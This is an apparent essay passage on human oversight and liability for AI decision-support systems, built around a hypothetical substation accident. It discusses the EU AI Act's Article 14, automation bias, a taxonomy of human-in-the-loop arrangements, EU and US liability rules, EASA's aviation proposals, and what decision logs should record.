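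Article 14 did not yet apply as of December 2026. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses including critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

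Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an AI system used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An assistant that can send power through an occupied substation probably counts, even if the developer sells it as a way to cut costs. The rules also don't cover a system that a private company puts into service before they apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A grid assistant installed in 2026 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years.

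The duty concerning automation bias is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that Article 14 places it on the provider, while the deployer (here, the grid company) controls workload and working conditions, which also cause over-reliance. Article 26 does require deployers to choose competent people for oversight. But a provider might treat a warning notice as enough to meet its own duty. Bias is hard to prove from one decision, though Laux and Ruschemeier note that a record of many decisions may reveal it.

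### Which arrangements give the human real influence?

"Human in the loop" can describe almost any arrangement with a person in it. Chiodo and colleagues classify these arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program can query an outside source, called an oracle, while it runs. They treat the human as the oracle and look at how often the program sends the human a "real query", meaning one where different answers, not counting stopping the program, lead to different possible results.

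| Arrangement | Real queries | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The operator can let the system's plan proceed or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The operator chooses among three finished plans |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The operator rules out the substation, the system searches again, and the operator's next answer changes the search further |

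Only the last gives the operator much influence over which options exist. Approving or rejecting a single recommendation counts as trivial monitoring, however carefully the operator does it. GridOptions, which offers a menu of ready-made plans, is closest to endpoint action.

The test also exposes sham involvement. If a system asks the operator ten questions but would produce the same plan whatever the answers, none of those questions counts as a real query. An auditor can check for this by changing the answers and running the system again.

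The mathematics leaves out human limits, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but a person can answer the questions and can't work through the list. Someone who answers many questions can also get tired or start answering without much thought.

They argue that current EU law is mostly written for the first two arrangements, and they want it to encourage the third. Courts can already consider how much a nominally human decision relied on an automated system. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, lenders formally made the final decision, but they relied so heavily on the agency's automated score that the EU's top court treated the score itself as an automated decision. That ruling applied the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions about individuals, not the switching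 of power lines.

Chiodo and colleagues also see an unavoidable trade-off in which more exchanges make it easier to explain how a decision came about, but harder to determine whose contribution caused the harm. I think they overstate this. In trivial monitoring, investigators can easily identify who pressed the button, but that person may have contributed almost nothing. In a longer exchange, they can rerun the system with one answer changed and see whether the plan changes too. They can't rerun the operator, so some uncertainty remains, but they can ask each party for an explanation without first finding the one decisive step.

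### Who can be liable?

The injured worker may have claims against several parties. The table compares the EU, where national law still governs most claims, with the United States, where state law does.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can be liable if carelessness caused the injury; prosecutors may also bring charges | Much the same |
| Grid company | Can be liable for its own failings and often for its employees' carelessness; will have deployer's duties under the AI Act | Usually liable for its employees' carelessness toward outsiders |
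| Developer | Can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness; will have provider's duties under the AI Act | Can be liable for carelessness or a defective product, though courts disagree about when software is a product |

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a claim against the developer more realistic. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The worker would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A system that approves switching based on crew records nearly two hours old, without giving a warning, could well be found defective. If the developer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective.

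In both Germany and the United States, insurance schemes generally compensate people injured at work, who then usually can't sue their own employer. The developer may therefore be the main party they can sue.

Radiologists disagree about who should be liable for harm involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* describes a European survey in which 41 per cent of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

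Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases when nobody can establish which contribution caused the harm. Workers had inhaled asbestos fibres while working for several employers and later developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, but couldn't prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma that same year. A victim could now recover the full amount from any one of the employers, and the employers could then divide it among themselves.

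Parliament's version seems the better model for the substation, because the worker wouldn't have to wait while the grid company and the developer argued about whose failure mattered more. The companies can work out between themselves how to turn the counterfactual scores, which don't add to 100 per cent, into shares of the bill that do.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the three-month consultation opened in November 2025.

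The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, from assistance to human-AI teaming. It includes guidance on human factors, meaning how well a system suits its users' abilities and limits. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for "a clear and workable human role". Users also need enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. The Uber employee's role was clear but not workable, because few people could hover over a steering wheel for long and stay alert.

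Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which covers the same two levels, comes closer to joint decision making. Its human-factors objectives for collaborative systems include arguing for a better strategy, responding when the user rejects a proposal, and detecting the user's poor decisions when time is short. Article 14 contains nothing as specific. If binding aviation rules adopted such objectives, an airline or a pilot could point to them after an accident and ask why the system had not objected.

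### What the record must contain

Investigators can't apply any of these tests without knowing what passed between the operator and the system. A log that contains only "switching approved, 17:44" supports just one conclusion, that the operator approved it. A useful record of the same four minutes would look more like this:

| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | Shown: overload alarm; two other alarms waiting | How much attention the operator could give |
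| 17:41 | Shown: three remedies, switching first; age of the crew records visible only on a second screen | What the operator could have known |
| 17:42 | Asked: "Why switching?" Answered: "Lowest expected cost" | Whether the operator looked for reasons, and whether the answer was true |
| 17:43 | Simulated: switching only | Which alternatives the operator examined |
| 17:43 | Objections: none; crew check used records from 16:00 | What the system's silence meant |
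| 17:44 | Overruled: nothing; operator approves switching | Who made the final choice, and how much time was left |

The last entry shows that the operator still had 13 minutes to decide on switching. That counts against the operator, who had time to telephone. The entry before it counts against the developer, whose system treated an outdated check as a pass.

When the operator overrules an objection, the record should include the objection and the operator's reason. The company also has to keep the exact version of the system and the data it used, especially if the system keeps learning. Without them, investigators can't rerun the decision with current crew records to see whether a warning would have appeared.

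A log doesn't record what the operator noticed or believed. Devitt suggests adding questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an interview technique in which investigators take a person through a past decision step by step. Investigators could ask whether the operator thought the system had checked for crews, and who the operator believed was responsible for checking.

### Do records protect the company at the operator's expense?

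Operators have good reason to be suspicious of such a detailed record. It shows every question they failed to ask and when, while there may be no record of the meeting where managers decided to leave one person on the evening shift. A one-sided log would make it easier for the public to punish operators for their institution's failures, as Devitt fears.

Radiologists already face a version of this question when they overrule an AI. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images, so a radiologist who wrongly dismisses one leaves evidence that the AI had found the problem. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when overriding the AI. The worry may fade with experience. Radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an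 artificial intelligence software*, a study in Britain's National Health Service, were wary at first but soon became comfortable overruling the software.

Keeping no record wouldn't protect the operator, though. Everyone would still know who approved the switching, and the operator would have only their own word as evidence that the system had raised no objection. In the Uber case, data from the car helped investigators establish that the warning came a fifth of a second before impact. Investigators obtained evidence of the company's failures as well as the employee's inattention.

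The better answer to the worry is a record that also covers the company. It should show when the link to the crew records failed, whom the system alerted, who set the staffing, and who decided that an outdated check could pass without a warning. The operator should have the same access to it as the company's lawyers and be able to add their own account. Someone outside the company should hold a copy, so that nobody can edit the record or release only the damaging parts.

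Even a complete record is easy to misread once the reader knows that a worker was hurt. The age of the crew records then seems impossible to miss, although it was in small type on a second screen. Investigators can guard against this by giving the record up to 17:44 to several experienced operators who haven't heard about the accident, with the same alarms waiting and the same few minutes to decide. If most of them also approve the switching without telephoning, investigators should spend less time on the operator and more on the people who designed the job.
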